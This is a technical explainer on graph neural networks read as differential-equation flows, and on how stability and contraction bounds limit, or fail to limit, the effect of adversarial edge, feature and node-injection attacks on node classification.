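# Graph neural networks as dynamical systems of node features, and what this says about their robustness

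## How is a graph neural network read as a dynamical system, and what does an attacker change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be scientific papers and the edges citations, or the nodes atoms and the edges chemical bonds. Each node has a list of numbers, called its feature vector, which the network repeatedly updates by combining it with the feature vectors of the node's neighbours. A last step turns each vector into a prediction, such as a paper's subject.

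Tampering with a graph, even by adding a few edges or fake nodes, can greatly reduce a GNN's accuracy. Researchers have studied such attacks, and defences against them, since about 2018. One family of defences treats each layer of the network as a small step in time. A differential equation then describes how the feature vectors change from layer to layer, much as one describes how heat moves through a metal plate. Mathematicians have studied for over a century how far a disturbance can push such a system from its undisturbed path. Their theorems might therefore limit how far an attack can move a prediction, provided they cover that kind of disturbance.

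### Classifying the nodes of a citation graph

A common test case is Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has a 1,433-entry vector recording which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their network using the word vectors and citations of the whole collection, but the subject labels of only 20 papers per class. The network then predicted the subjects of other papers, a task called node classification.

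The data consists of a feature matrix X and an adjacency matrix A. X has one row per node, and for Cora it begins with 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns. The entry of A in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A is symmetric because Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations.

Each layer of their graph convolutional network (GCN) has the form

X(k+1) = σ( Â X(k) W(k) ).

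Here Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself and its entries rescaled to compensate for differences in the number of neighbours. W(k) is a matrix of weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, which researchers call message passing. Each layer carries information one citation further.

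Message passing helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, a tendency known as homophily. But message passing also makes the network vulnerable, because an edge to a paper from another field pulls the node's vector towards that field, whether the citation is genuine or an attacker added it.

### Layers as steps in time

A GCN layer overwrites the features. Many deep networks use residual layers instead, which keep the features and add a correction:

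X(k+1) = X(k) + h F(X(k), A).

F is the correction that the layer computes and h is a step size, equal to 1 in an ordinary residual network. Moving X(k) to the left and dividing by h gives

(X(k+1) − X(k)) / h = F(X(k), A).

If one layer lasts for a time h, the left side is the rate at which the features change. Now let the number of layers K grow while h shrinks, so that the total time T = Kh stays the same. The left side approaches a derivative, and the network approaches the differential equation

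dX/dt = F(X, A).

The argument also works in reverse, from the differential equation to the network. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, evaluates F at the current state, adds h times that value to the state, and repeats. A residual network with K layers carries out K steps of Euler's method.

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) turned this observation, which they credit to papers from 2017 and 2018, into a type of model. They replaced the fixed list of layers with a neural network trained to compute F and a numerical solver that carries the input forward to time T. On images of handwritten digits, the model's error rate was 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters.

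On a graph, F also depends on the edges. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, call the resulting models graph neural flows. F is the flow's vector field, which gives the direction and speed of change for every possible state of the features.

The differential equation is a good description only if F stays the same or changes slowly from layer to layer, and if the steps are small. The residual form doesn't guarantee this, because any layer that preserves the length of the feature vectors can be written that way, with F defined as the layer's output minus its input and h set to 1. A stack of GCN layers, each with its own weights, then has a different F at every step, and its features need not stay close to any smooth path.

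Chamberlain, Rowbottom and colleagues (2021) met the first condition in *GRAND* by using the same weights at all times. They consider this a limitation, but it greatly reduces the number of parameters. On a large graph of arXiv papers, their model needed 70,000, while the best competing network needed 1.63 million and was slightly more accurate. The condition on step size is applied less strictly. Zhao and colleagues ran their own flow up to T = 3 with Euler steps of length 1, so the computation is a three-layer network.

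The flow runs between an encoder and a readout. The encoder compresses each node's raw features (1,433 word entries on Cora) into a shorter vector, of length 64 for instance, and these vectors form the rows of the initial state X(0). The solver carries X(0) to X(T), where T is the integration time chosen by the designer. The readout then converts each row of X(T) into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In GRAND, the encoder and the readout are both linear.

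Suppose the encoder can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most e, the flow by at most c and the readout by at most r. The class scores can then move by up to e·c·r times the size of the original change, and the prediction flips once a wrong class overtakes the right one. Robustness therefore depends on all three factors and on the initial gap between the two highest scores, but a theorem about the flow controls only c.

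### GRAND, where features spread like heat

GRAND stands for Graph Neural Diffusion. (A defence of 2020, the Graph Random Neural Network, has the same acronym and turns up in the same literature.) Its equation is

dX/dt = (A(X) − I) X,

where I is the identity matrix and A(X) is the attention matrix. The attention matrix has zeros wherever the adjacency matrix has them, but in place of the ones it has weights that depend on the features. For a single node i the equation becomes

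dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i).

Each node's features move towards the weighted average of its neighbours' features, and they move faster the further they are from that average. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones in the same way, faster when the temperature difference is larger.

The model computes the weights by comparing feature vectors. For each edge, it multiplies x_i by one learned matrix and x_j by another, then divides the inner product of the results by a constant. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum over the node's neighbours) turns these scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1 in every row. The model can thus learn to give little weight to edges between papers on different subjects.

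If a paper has a single feature of value 0.9 and two equally weighted neighbours with values 0.3 and 0.5, the neighbours' average is 0.4, so the paper's feature changes at a rate of −0.5. An Euler step with h = 0.5 brings it to 0.65, and a step with h = 1 replaces it with the average, 0.4. In general, a step produces (1 − h)X + hA(X)X, a blend of old features and averaged ones. This formula explains a small difference between two accounts of how GRAND relates to the graph attention network (GAT), an earlier GNN with learned edge weights. The survey *From Continuous Dynamics to Graph Neural Networks* (2023) equates an Euler step of GRAND with the propagation rule of a GAT, while Chamberlain and colleagues specify a GAT with a residual connection and no nonlinear function between layers. The residual part cancels at h = 1 but remains for smaller h.

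GRAND has a nonlinear version, which recomputes the attention weights as the features change, and a linear version, which keeps them constant. With constant weights the equation has an exact solution, X(T) = exp((A − I)T) X(0), so the linear version is much easier to analyse. It also classifies no worse than the nonlinear version. Without an attack, on the standard split of Cora into training and test papers, Chamberlain and colleagues measured 84.7% accuracy for linear GRAND, 83.6% for the nonlinear version, 82.8% for GAT and 81.9% for GCN.

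### What each attack does to the system

An attacker replaces the graph (A, X) with an altered graph (A′, X′) to maximize the network's error within a budget. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines this budget for two kinds of attack. A modification attack alters the existing graph, and its budget limits the number of changed entries in A and the size of the change to any feature. An injection attack adds new nodes and edges without changing the existing ones. Its budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have, and the new nodes' features must stay within the range already found in the data.

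Changing the features of existing nodes changes the initial state X(0) but leaves the vector field the same. Classical stability theory deals with this situation. Linear GRAND is slightly more complicated. Its weights are constant during the flow but still depend on features, so a model that computes them from the starting features will get a different matrix for the attacked input, and therefore follow a different linear equation.

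An attacker who changes the edges changes the vector field. In the example above, suppose the attacker links the paper to a third neighbour with the value −1.2, and all three neighbours have equal weight. Their average falls to −0.13 and the rate of change goes from −0.5 to −1.03, although the paper's own feature is still 0.9. Song, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, express this through the graph Laplacian, the matrix that drives heat flow on a graph. Changing the edges changes the Laplacian, and therefore the solution. Zhao and colleagues treat the edges, like the learned weights, as parameters of the system.

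An altered field acts on the features for as long as the flow runs. If E = X′ − X is the gap between attacked and clean features, then

dE/dt = [F(X′, A′) − F(X, A′)] + [F(X, A′) − F(X, A)].

The first bracket describes how the altered field stretches or shrinks the existing gap between the two sets of features. The second is a new perturbation at every moment, and it does not vanish when the two sets coincide. A theorem about initial states covers only the first bracket.

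An attacker also has to add or remove whole edges, so even the smallest change may be large for the node it affects. A paper in Cora has four neighbours on average. If all neighbours have equal weight, a new neighbour would supply a fifth of what such a paper receives.

An injected node enlarges the state and alters the field too. With m new nodes the feature matrix gains m rows and the adjacency matrix m rows and m columns:

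X′ = [ X ; X_atk ],  A′ = [ A , B ; Bᵀ , C ].

B holds the edges between old and new nodes, and C holds the edges among the new ones. The clean and attacked states now have different dimensions, so their difference is undefined. Adding m isolated nodes with constant features to the clean graph fixes this. An injection is then equivalent to changing edges and freely choosing m initial feature vectors.

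Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can imitate any added edge between nodes u and v by placing a new node between them and choosing its features suitably, and that tuning those features further can do more damage. For a simplified linear GNN without a defence, they prove that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best modification attack, with an equal or smaller budget. But the tuning makes the new nodes look less and less like their neighbours. A defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can then remove most of the new nodes, unless the attacker accepts a weaker attack to keep them inconspicuous.

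The analysis so far assumes a trained network with fixed weights. An attack on the input of such a network is an evasion attack. A poisoning attack alters the training graph, so it also changes the learned weights in the attention, encoder and readout. Stability theorems compare two runs of one trained model, whereas poisoning produces a second model with different weights. A bound for either model therefore does not limit the effect of training on the altered graph. In many poisoning experiments, the network also makes its predictions on the altered graph, so the altered edges change the field both directly and through the learned weights.

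Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In *Lyapunov Stable Graph Neural Flow*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a white-box attacker as one with full information about the model, and a black-box attacker as one who can use the graph data but has no access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker usually trains a substitute network, attacks it, and hopes that the altered graph also misleads the target. Attacking the target directly can do much more damage. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GRAND correctly classified 87.5% of Cora's test nodes without an attack, 41.8% under a black-box injection attack, and 14.7% when the attacker used the same method directly on GRAND.

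### The attacks and graphs in the experiments

Six attacks recur in the tests of graph neural flows. Four of them inject nodes:

- PGD injection connects the new nodes at random. It then adjusts their features by projected gradient descent, which means following the gradient of the error and pulling the features back into the permitted range after each step.
- TDGIA chooses where to attach its nodes by looking for weak points in the structure of the graph. *TDGIA* (2021) reports an 8.08% drop in performance from nodes numbering 1% of the targets, against 3.7% for the best attack entered in the KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition.
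- SPEIT comes from the winning team of that competition. It generates the new nodes' edges first and optimises their features afterwards.
- MetaGIA uses gradients for both, and updates edges and features in repeated rounds.

Metattack and Nettack modify the existing graph. Metattack, which Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann published in 2019, is a poisoning attack on overall accuracy. It optimises the training graph by choosing the edge changes that most increase the error after training. Nettack, which the same two researchers published with Amir Akbarnejad in 2018, targets one node at a time. It uses a simplified linear model to choose which edges and features to alter, and keeps the distribution of node degrees close to the original so that the change is hard to notice.

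Most of the tests use four graphs. The figures for the three citation graphs come from Kipf and Welling. The fourth graph, Polblogs, is a set of American political blogs from the 2004 election. Its figures are for the largest connected part, which attack studies generally use.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
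| Citeseer | 3,327 papers | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 papers | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 blogs | 16,714 | none | 2 |

Some studies also keep only the largest connected component of each citation graph, which leaves 2,485 papers in Cora, so accuracies from different studies are not always comparable.

The attacks in these experiments can be large. On Cora, Zhao and colleagues allowed 60 injected nodes with up to 20 edges each, which adds about 2% more nodes but up to 1,200 edges, or 22% more. On Pubmed, they allowed 200 nodes with up to 100 edges each, which could add 45% more edges. For Metattack, they altered up to a quarter of the edges, and at that level the accuracy of an ordinary GCN on Polblogs fell from 95.7% to 49.2%, about chance for two classes. A theorem that holds for sufficiently small disturbances may not apply to attacks this large.

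The first GNNs, in 2005 and 2009, were dynamical systems that repeated a single contracting update until the features settled at a fixed point. Later designs no longer required the features to converge, and neural differential equations brought the dynamical view back in continuous time. In 2022, Song and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied how robust diffusion models such as GRAND were to attack. They concentrated on changed edges and reported that these models withstood them better than other GNNs. A year later, Zhao and colleagues objected that "stability" has several meanings in dynamical systems theory, some of which concern the initial state and others the vector field.

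## What does each notion of stability promise about a perturbed input?

Whether an attack on the features changes the prediction depends on how far apart the clean and attacked trajectories are at time T. Most definitions of stability instead compare one trajectory with an equilibrium, or describe where the features end up as time goes to infinity.

### What the definitions compare

Zhao and colleagues examine graph neural flows under several definitions of stability. They write z(t) for the state of the system, which consists of the features of all nodes at time t.

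The weakest property is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability. A flow is BIBO stable if, for any bounded input, there is a number M such that ‖z(t)‖ < M at all times. Altered features then cannot make the output grow without limit. But the region ‖z‖ < M normally contains the features of every class, so an attack can still move a node from one class to another within that region.

Lyapunov stability concerns an equilibrium z_e, a state in which the vector field is zero. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that all trajectories starting within δ of z_e stay within ε of it forever. This also bears on feature attacks, but a clean graph rarely starts at an equilibrium, where the flow would leave its features unchanged. The definition also doesn't fix the size of δ, which may be smaller than the attacker's budget. In a linear flow with a constant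 matrix, the gap between any two trajectories obeys the same equation as the trajectories themselves, so if the zero state is stable, the gap can grow by at most a constant factor. In a nonlinear flow, the stability of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee such a bound.

Asymptotic stability also requires that trajectories starting close enough to z_e converge to it as t → ∞. But the network stops at T, and a perturbation can grow before it shrinks. One example is dz/dt = Bz, where B has the rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues of B are −1, so every trajectory converges to zero. But a perturbation of (0, 1) grows to (3.68, 0.37) by t = 1, which is 3.7 times as long.

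Structural stability concerns small changes to the vector field, so it could bear on attacks that change edges. A flow is structurally stable if, after any small enough change, a homeomorphism (a continuous, reversible deformation of the space of states) carries the old trajectories onto the new ones. The number of equilibria stays the same, but they can move. Suppose dz/dt = c − z and the readout chooses the class by the sign of z. Changing c from 0.1 to −0.1 still leaves one attracting equilibrium but moves it across the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the loss of structural stability with an attack that leaves fewer stable equilibria than classes. That would cause errors, but an attacker can also cause them just by moving an equilibrium.

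Conservative stability means that some quantity, often interpreted as energy, stays constant along each trajectory. Zhao and colleagues build their model on this property and expect it to improve robustness to changes in both features and edges. But conservation alone does not limit how far apart two trajectories can move. For example, two identical frictionless pendulums released at equal small angles on either side of upright have the same energy but fall in opposite directions.

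Contraction directly compares the trajectories of the original and perturbed inputs. A flow is contractive if the distance between any two trajectories never grows, and strictly contractive if it shrinks. This covers feature attacks of any size, but attacks on edges need an additional term in the bound.

### From a stability constant to an unchanged prediction

If the attacker has changed only the features, both trajectories follow the same field F, and the gap E = X′ − X between them satisfies

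d‖E‖²/dt = 2⟨E, F(X′) − F(X)⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Suppose F has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that ‖F(X′) − F(X)‖ ≤ L‖X′ − X‖ for every pair of states. Then the right side is at most 2L‖E‖², and integrating from 0 to T gives

‖E(T)‖ ≤ exp(LT) ‖E(0)‖.

*Ortho-ODE* (2023) limits L by placing orthogonality constraints on the learned dynamics. But L is never negative, so this bound can never show that a perturbation shrinks. The bound uses only the size of the difference between F(X′) and F(X), even though a difference that points against E makes E shrink.

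Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, use a constant μ that takes account of direction. It satisfies ⟨E, F(X′) − F(X)⟩ ≤ μ‖E‖² for every pair of states, which gives

‖E(T)‖ ≤ exp(μT) ‖E(0)‖.

The number μ is the largest logarithmic norm, over all states, of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F. The logarithmic norm of J is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. A negative μ means strict contraction, μ = 0 means that no gap grows, and a small positive μ allows limited growth.

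The two constants can be far apart. In linear GRAND with a fixed, symmetric attention matrix, L can be as large as 2 while μ is 0. At T = 3 the first bound allows a perturbation to grow 403-fold and the second allows no growth. For the matrix B above, μ is 4 even though both eigenvalues are −1, so the logarithmic norm reveals temporary growth that the eigenvalues do not. Guglielmi and colleagues add that when the matrix changes with time, the system may not converge even if the eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment.

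A linear readout gives class c the score w_c·x_i(T) + b_c for node i. If y is the predicted class, let m_c be its lead, or margin, over class c. The attack changes this margin by (w_y − w_c)·e_i, where e_i is the node's row of E(T). The change is at most ‖w_y − w_c‖ ‖e_i‖, and ‖e_i‖ cannot exceed ‖E(T)‖. So the prediction stays the same if

exp(μT) ‖E(0)‖ ‖w_y − w_c‖ < m_c for every other class c.

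Certified image classifiers use the same reasoning. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) first bound how much each score can change, and assume that the winning score falls and its rival rises as far as those bounds allow. They then obtain a tighter test by bounding how much the difference between the two scores can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements such a pairwise test. For a linear readout, the pairwise constant is ‖w_y − w_c‖.

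For example, let the margin be 1, ‖w_y − w_c‖ = 2 and T = 3. If L = 2 is the only known constant, the condition allows an initial perturbation of size 0.0012. With μ = 0 it allows 0.5, and with μ = −0.5 it allows 2.24. These sizes are measured at the encoder's output. For a perturbation of the raw features, one must first multiply its size by the norm of the encoder's matrix, as *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) does for a network with a linear layer on each side of the flow.

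The figure of 2.24 assumes that the margin is still 1 after the contraction, even though contraction also pulls the classes together. In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) warn that enforcing contraction can greatly reduce the share of correctly classified test samples, so they aim for a factor exp(μT) moderately above 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that even a large certified radius guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

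For an attack on edges, let η be the largest size of F(X, A′) − F(X, A) along the clean trajectory, and let μ be the constant of the altered field. The same calculation gives

‖E(T)‖ ≤ exp(μT) ‖E(0)‖ + η (exp(μT) − 1)/μ.

The new term equals ηT when μ = 0 and stays below η/|μ| when μ is negative. Contraction therefore also limits the effect of changed edges, but the bound is proportional to η, which depends on how many edges the attacker changes and on the features of the nodes they connect.

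### The layer-by-layer bound for ordinary GNNs

An ordinary network has no exponential bound, but one can multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The product is a valid bound for the whole network, though Brau and colleagues describe it as typically far too pessimistic. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a bound of this kind for GCNs. They consider perturbed features within a budget ε and ask how probable it is that the output moves by more than a threshold σ. For a network with K layers, they bound this probability by

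γ = ‖W(1)‖ ··· ‖W(K)‖ · ŵ · ε / σ.

The factor ŵ is the total weight of all walks of K − 1 steps from a node, maximized over the nodes of the graph. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks do more harm in dense graphs, where altered features spread along more walks.

A residual layer X + hF(X) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + hL, so K layers have a constant of at most (1 + hL)^K, which is at most exp(LT) for T = Kh. The exponential bound with L is therefore the layer-by-layer bound in continuous time. The bound with μ is tighter because it uses the norm of I + hJ, where J can cancel part of I, instead of adding the norms of I and hJ. A flow doesn't necessarily have a better bound than a GCN, because its μ may be large after training, while the GCN's weight norms may be small.

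Abbahaddou and colleagues use their theorem to motivate a GCN with nearly orthonormal weight matrices. It classified 71.1% of nodes correctly under a gradient-based attack on the features of Cora, compared with 54.1% for the ordinary GCN. This is evidence that controlling the weights helps, but it doesn't show that γ is small. An orthonormal matrix never lengthens a vector, but the feature theorem depends on each matrix's largest row or column sum of absolute values, which can reach 4 for a 16-by-16 orthonormal matrix.

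They also bound the effect of changed edges. This bound is proportional to ‖X‖, so it tends to grow with the size of the graph. If all weight norms are 1, the bound contains the factor 1 + K and grows linearly with depth, much as ηT grows with integration time.

### When GRAND is stable

Zhao and colleagues analyse GRAND in the slightly more general form dX/dt = (A(X) − αI)X, where Chamberlain and colleagues set α = 1. The 2023 theorem by Zhao and colleagues depends on α and on the attention matrix A(X). A matrix with nonnegative entries is row-stochastic if each row sums to 1, column-stochastic if each column sums to 1, and doubly stochastic if both conditions hold.

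| Attention matrix | α = 1 | α > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed during the flow, doubly stochastic | BIBO and Lyapunov stable | All features converge to zero |
| Constant, row- or column-stochastic | BIBO and Lyapunov stable if the graph is strongly connected | All features converge to zero |

When the matrix is constant and column-stochastic and α = 1, the flow conserves the sum of each feature over all nodes. Zhao and colleagues prove that the flow is then asymptotically stable under perturbations that leave these sums unchanged, provided that the graph is strongly connected and aperiodic. A graph is strongly connected if a path leads from every node to every other, and aperiodic if its cycle lengths have no common divisor above 1.

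The proof for recomputed attention follows the total size of the features. A doubly stochastic matrix never lengthens a vector, so Zhao and colleagues obtain

d‖X‖²/dt ≤ 2(1 − α)‖X‖².

At α = 1 the features cannot grow, and above 1 they shrink to zero. But GRAND's softmax makes only the rows sum to 1, as *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* (2022) notes, so nonlinear GRAND in its usual form does not meet this condition. Its features still stay bounded, because each node moves towards a weighted average of its neighbours and so no feature leaves the range of the starting values. For the same reason, a state in which all nodes have equal features is Lyapunov stable.

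Neither argument compares two trajectories, and these can diverge when attention is recomputed. Take a node with value 0 and two neighbours with values 3 and −3, and let the attention score of an edge be the product of the values at its ends. The two neighbours have equal weight, so the node stays at 0. If an attacker raises the node's value slightly, the neighbour at 3 gets more weight, and the perturbation initially grows at a rate of 8, which more than doubles it in a tenth of a time unit. This rate increases with the spread of the neighbours' features, so no single constant L holds for all inputs. Brau and colleagues likewise say that standard layers other than attention have Lipschitz constants.

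If the weights are constant and row-stochastic and α = 1, each node's perturbation at time T is a weighted average of the initial perturbations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The margin condition for a single node therefore holds with a growth factor of 1. The Euclidean length of the perturbation across all nodes can still grow. For example, suppose a hub has 99 neighbours that are connected only to it, and each node averages its neighbours equally. A perturbation of size 1 at the hub then spreads until all 100 nodes have moved by one half, which gives a total length of 5. The guarantee also assumes that the attack does not change the weights, but GRAND computes them from the features.

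Raising α above 1 adds asymptotic stability but no robustness. With constant weights, the solution for any α is the solution for α = 1 multiplied by exp(−(α − 1)T). At α = 2 and T = 3, this shrinks the clean features, the perturbation and the distance between classes to 5% of their size. A linear readout with weights 20 times as large then makes the same predictions as before.

### A contractive flow that changes the prediction

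Zhao and colleagues make a similar point with the two-dimensional flow x′ = diag(−1, −5)x. Both components decay to zero, the second five times as fast as the first. Suppose that a point belongs to class 1 if its second component is larger than its first, and to class 2 otherwise. The clean input is (0, 1), and the attacker changes it to (0.01, 1). At time t the two trajectories have reached

(0, e^(−5t)) and (0.01e^(−t), e^(−5t)).

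The distance between the clean and attacked points is 0.01e^(−t), so they never move apart, and μ is −1. But the clean features shrink faster than this distance. The ratio of the perturbation to their length is 0.01e^(4t), which rises from 1% at t = 0 to 100% at t = ln(100)/4, or about 1.15. At that time, both components of the attacked point are about 0.0032. After that, the first component is larger, and the readout assigns the point to class 2. By t = 3, the first component is about 1,600 times the second.

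Here ‖w_y − w_c‖ is √2 and the margin is e^(−5T), so the margin condition becomes 0.01√2·e^(−T) < e^(−5T), which holds only for T below 1.06. The condition fails slightly before the prediction changes because it allows for the worst direction of perturbation. With L = 5 in place of μ = −1, the guarantee would end at T = 0.43.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that any linear classifier fails if the flow runs long enough. This is true of a classifier chosen in advance whose boundary passes through the origin between the two axes. A readout trained for a particular T could compensate by giving the second component more weight. At T = 3, it would have to multiply that component by e^12, or about 163,000, relative to the first to restore the original boundary. These large weights would offset the flow's contraction, so the product of the two would be no smaller. A stability constant therefore has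 to be compared with the distance between classes at the same T.

### Over-smoothing and the single equilibrium

In GRAND, the distance between classes also shrinks. *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* solves the linear version using the eigenvectors of its attention matrix. On a connected graph with an edge from each node to itself, every component of the features decays except the one that has the same value at all nodes, so the features of all nodes converge to a single vector. This effect is called over-smoothing. *ACMP* (2022) proves the corresponding result for constant symmetric weights. If the graph has disconnected parts, each part converges to its own value.

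Chamberlain and colleagues present GRAND as a remedy for over-smoothing, while *From Coupled Oscillators to Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that diffusion cannot completely eliminate it. The two views are compatible for a network that stops at a finite T. The 2023 paper reports that diffusion models still perform acceptably at greater depths than conventional GNNs.

Whether smoothing helps or harms depends on which perturbation the attacker chooses. For example, a large graph might have two classes whose nodes start at 1 and 0, with a readout that separates them at 0.5. Each node puts 80% of its fixed attention weight on its own class and 20% on the other. The distance between the classes decays as exp(−0.4t), so at T = 3 the two values are 0.65 and 0.35.

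If the attacker perturbs one node, averaging shrinks the perturbation to about 5% of its original size by T = 3 but preserves 30% of the distance between classes, so the flow makes that node safer. But if the attacker lowers every node by 0.2, the perturbation doesn't decay, because it lies along the one component that over-smoothing preserves. It moves the first class from 0.65 to 0.45, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. Without the flow, that class would have moved from 1 to 0.8 and kept its label.

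Zhao and colleagues argue that in any asymptotically stable flow with only one equilibrium, nodes of all classes must converge to one point. They add that GRAND keeps the same number of equilibria after an attack on its edges, so even Lyapunov and structural stability together may not protect it. The convergence argument is right for GRAND on a connected graph, because all rows of its equilibrium are equal. But an equilibrium of a graph neural flow is a whole feature matrix, and in general its rows can differ. A flow with one such equilibrium could still distinguish nodes by their positions in the graph, but after a long time its output would no longer depend on the input features, so neither an attacker nor the classifier could use them.

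A system with several separate equilibria avoids this loss. De Marinis and colleagues describe SODEF, a 2021 image classifier trained to have Lyapunov-stable equilibria pointing in different directions. A slightly perturbed image should converge to the same equilibrium as the original. But a flow with two separate attracting equilibria cannot be contractive everywhere, because two starting points on either side of the border between the regions of attraction can be arbitrarily close together and still end up at different equilibria.

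## Does diffusion protect predictions when edges are changed?

Changing an edge changes the vector field, which can alter the features' trajectory even if the flow never increases the distance between two trajectories. Song and colleagues argued in 2022 that diffusion limits this effect. They started from heat diffusion on a curved surface, where a slight change to the surface changes later temperatures only slightly.

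### From curved surfaces to graphs

A Riemannian manifold is a smooth space, such as the surface of a sphere, with a metric that defines lengths and angles at every point. Heat on a manifold follows the equation ∂φ/∂t = Δφ, where φ is the temperature and the Laplace operator Δ compares the temperature at each point with the average around it. For each time t, an operator P(t) turns the starting temperatures into the temperatures at time t. Mathematicians call these operators the heat semigroup because running the flow for time s and then time t has the same effect as running it for time s + t.

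A different metric gives a different Δ and therefore a different semigroup. Song and colleagues cite a 1998 theorem about heat in flat space with uneven conductivity, which shows that for any fixed t, the difference between two semigroups goes to zero as the difference between their conductivities does. This is plausible because the heat that reaches one point from another is an average over all random paths between them, and altering a small region affects only the paths that pass through it.

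Song and colleagues treat a graph as a discrete version of a manifold and its edges as the counterpart of the metric. The heat equation for the node features X becomes dX/dt = −LX, where L = D^(−1/2)(D − A)D^(−1/2) is the normalised graph Laplacian, A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Their Proposition 1 shows that if an attacker adds a matrix of small size ε to A, and every node has at least one neighbour before and after the attack, the features at time t change by an amount of order ε.

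### How large the change can be

A short calculation gives an explicit bound. Let L and L′ be the Laplacians of the clean and attacked graphs, and define

G(s) = exp(−(t − s)L′) exp(−sL).

This operator runs the clean flow for a time s and the attacked flow for the remaining time. At s = 0 it is the attacked flow, and at s = t it is the clean one. Its derivative is exp(−(t − s)L′)(L′ − L)exp(−sL), so

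exp(−tL) − exp(−tL′) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−(t − s)L′)(L′ − L)exp(−sL) ds.

Both Laplacians are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so neither exponential lengthens any vector. The integrand therefore has norm at most ‖L − L′‖, which gives

‖exp(−tL) − exp(−tL′)‖ ≤ t‖L − L′‖.

Multiplying by ‖X(0)‖ gives a bound on the change in the features. This is the earlier bound ηT for a flow with μ = 0, with η set to its largest possible value for features of norm ‖X(0)‖.

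Song and colleagues use a weaker inequality from a 1977 paper by Charles Van Loan, with an extra factor of exp(t‖L − L′‖). They also treat L as positive definite and conclude that the effect of an attack eventually decays exponentially. But a graph Laplacian always has a zero eigenvalue, because diffusion leaves some pattern of features unchanged. An attack can change which patterns stay fixed, and its effect then lasts forever.

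In *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue the opposite. They use Van Loan's inequality to get a bound with an exponential factor, which they take as a sign that diffusion could be highly sensitive to changed edges. For the symmetric Laplacian, the calculation above removes that factor because, unlike their argument, it uses the fact that neither flow lengthens the features. The earlier bounds with L and μ differ for the same reason.

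Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential upper bound does not mean that errors grow exponentially. On synthetic graphs, they found that the mean squared error of diffusion models grew faster than linearly with the change in the edges. This is compatible with a linear bound, because if a prediction drifts linearly, its squared error grows quadratically. They also trained models on older arXiv papers and tested them on papers from 2020. The diffusion model GRAND classified 48.0% correctly, and GCN and GAT each classified about 46.5% correctly, so diffusion was no more fragile than ordinary message passing under this natural change in the graph.

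Their own model adds attention between all pairs of nodes, and in their proof the attention matrix nearly cancels the contribution of the edges. But the model computes attention from node features alone, so if an attacker changes only the edges, the attention stays the same and cannot cancel the change.

### Four papers and one false citation

Suppose papers 1 and 2 cite each other, as do papers 3 and 4, and there are no other edges. The first pair belongs to one class and has feature 1, and the second pair belongs to another class and has feature −1. The readout predicts a paper's class from the sign of its feature. Before any edges are changed, diffusion with the unnormalised Laplacian D − A leaves the features (1, 1, −1, −1) constant, because neighbours already have equal features.

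The attacker now adds an edge between papers 2 and 3. The two pairs' features move toward each other, and at t = 3 they are about (0.21, 0.09, −0.09, −0.21). The change in the feature vector has length 1.71. All four signs are still correct, but paper 2's distance from the decision boundary has fallen by 91%.

The added edge changes the Laplacian by a matrix of norm 2, and the starting features have length 2, so the bound is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Van Loan's inequality gives a bound of about 4,800. The version with η, which accounts for the actual features, gives 8.5.

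Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026) propose in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* that a stability bound is informative only if it is smaller than a bound on the distance between any two outputs, whatever the graph. In the example, neither flow lengthens the features, so both outputs have length at most 2 and are at most 4 apart. The stability bound of 12 is larger than 4, so it is not informative. For any graph, the stability bound meets this standard only if t‖L − L′‖ is below 2, which in the example means stopping before t = 1.

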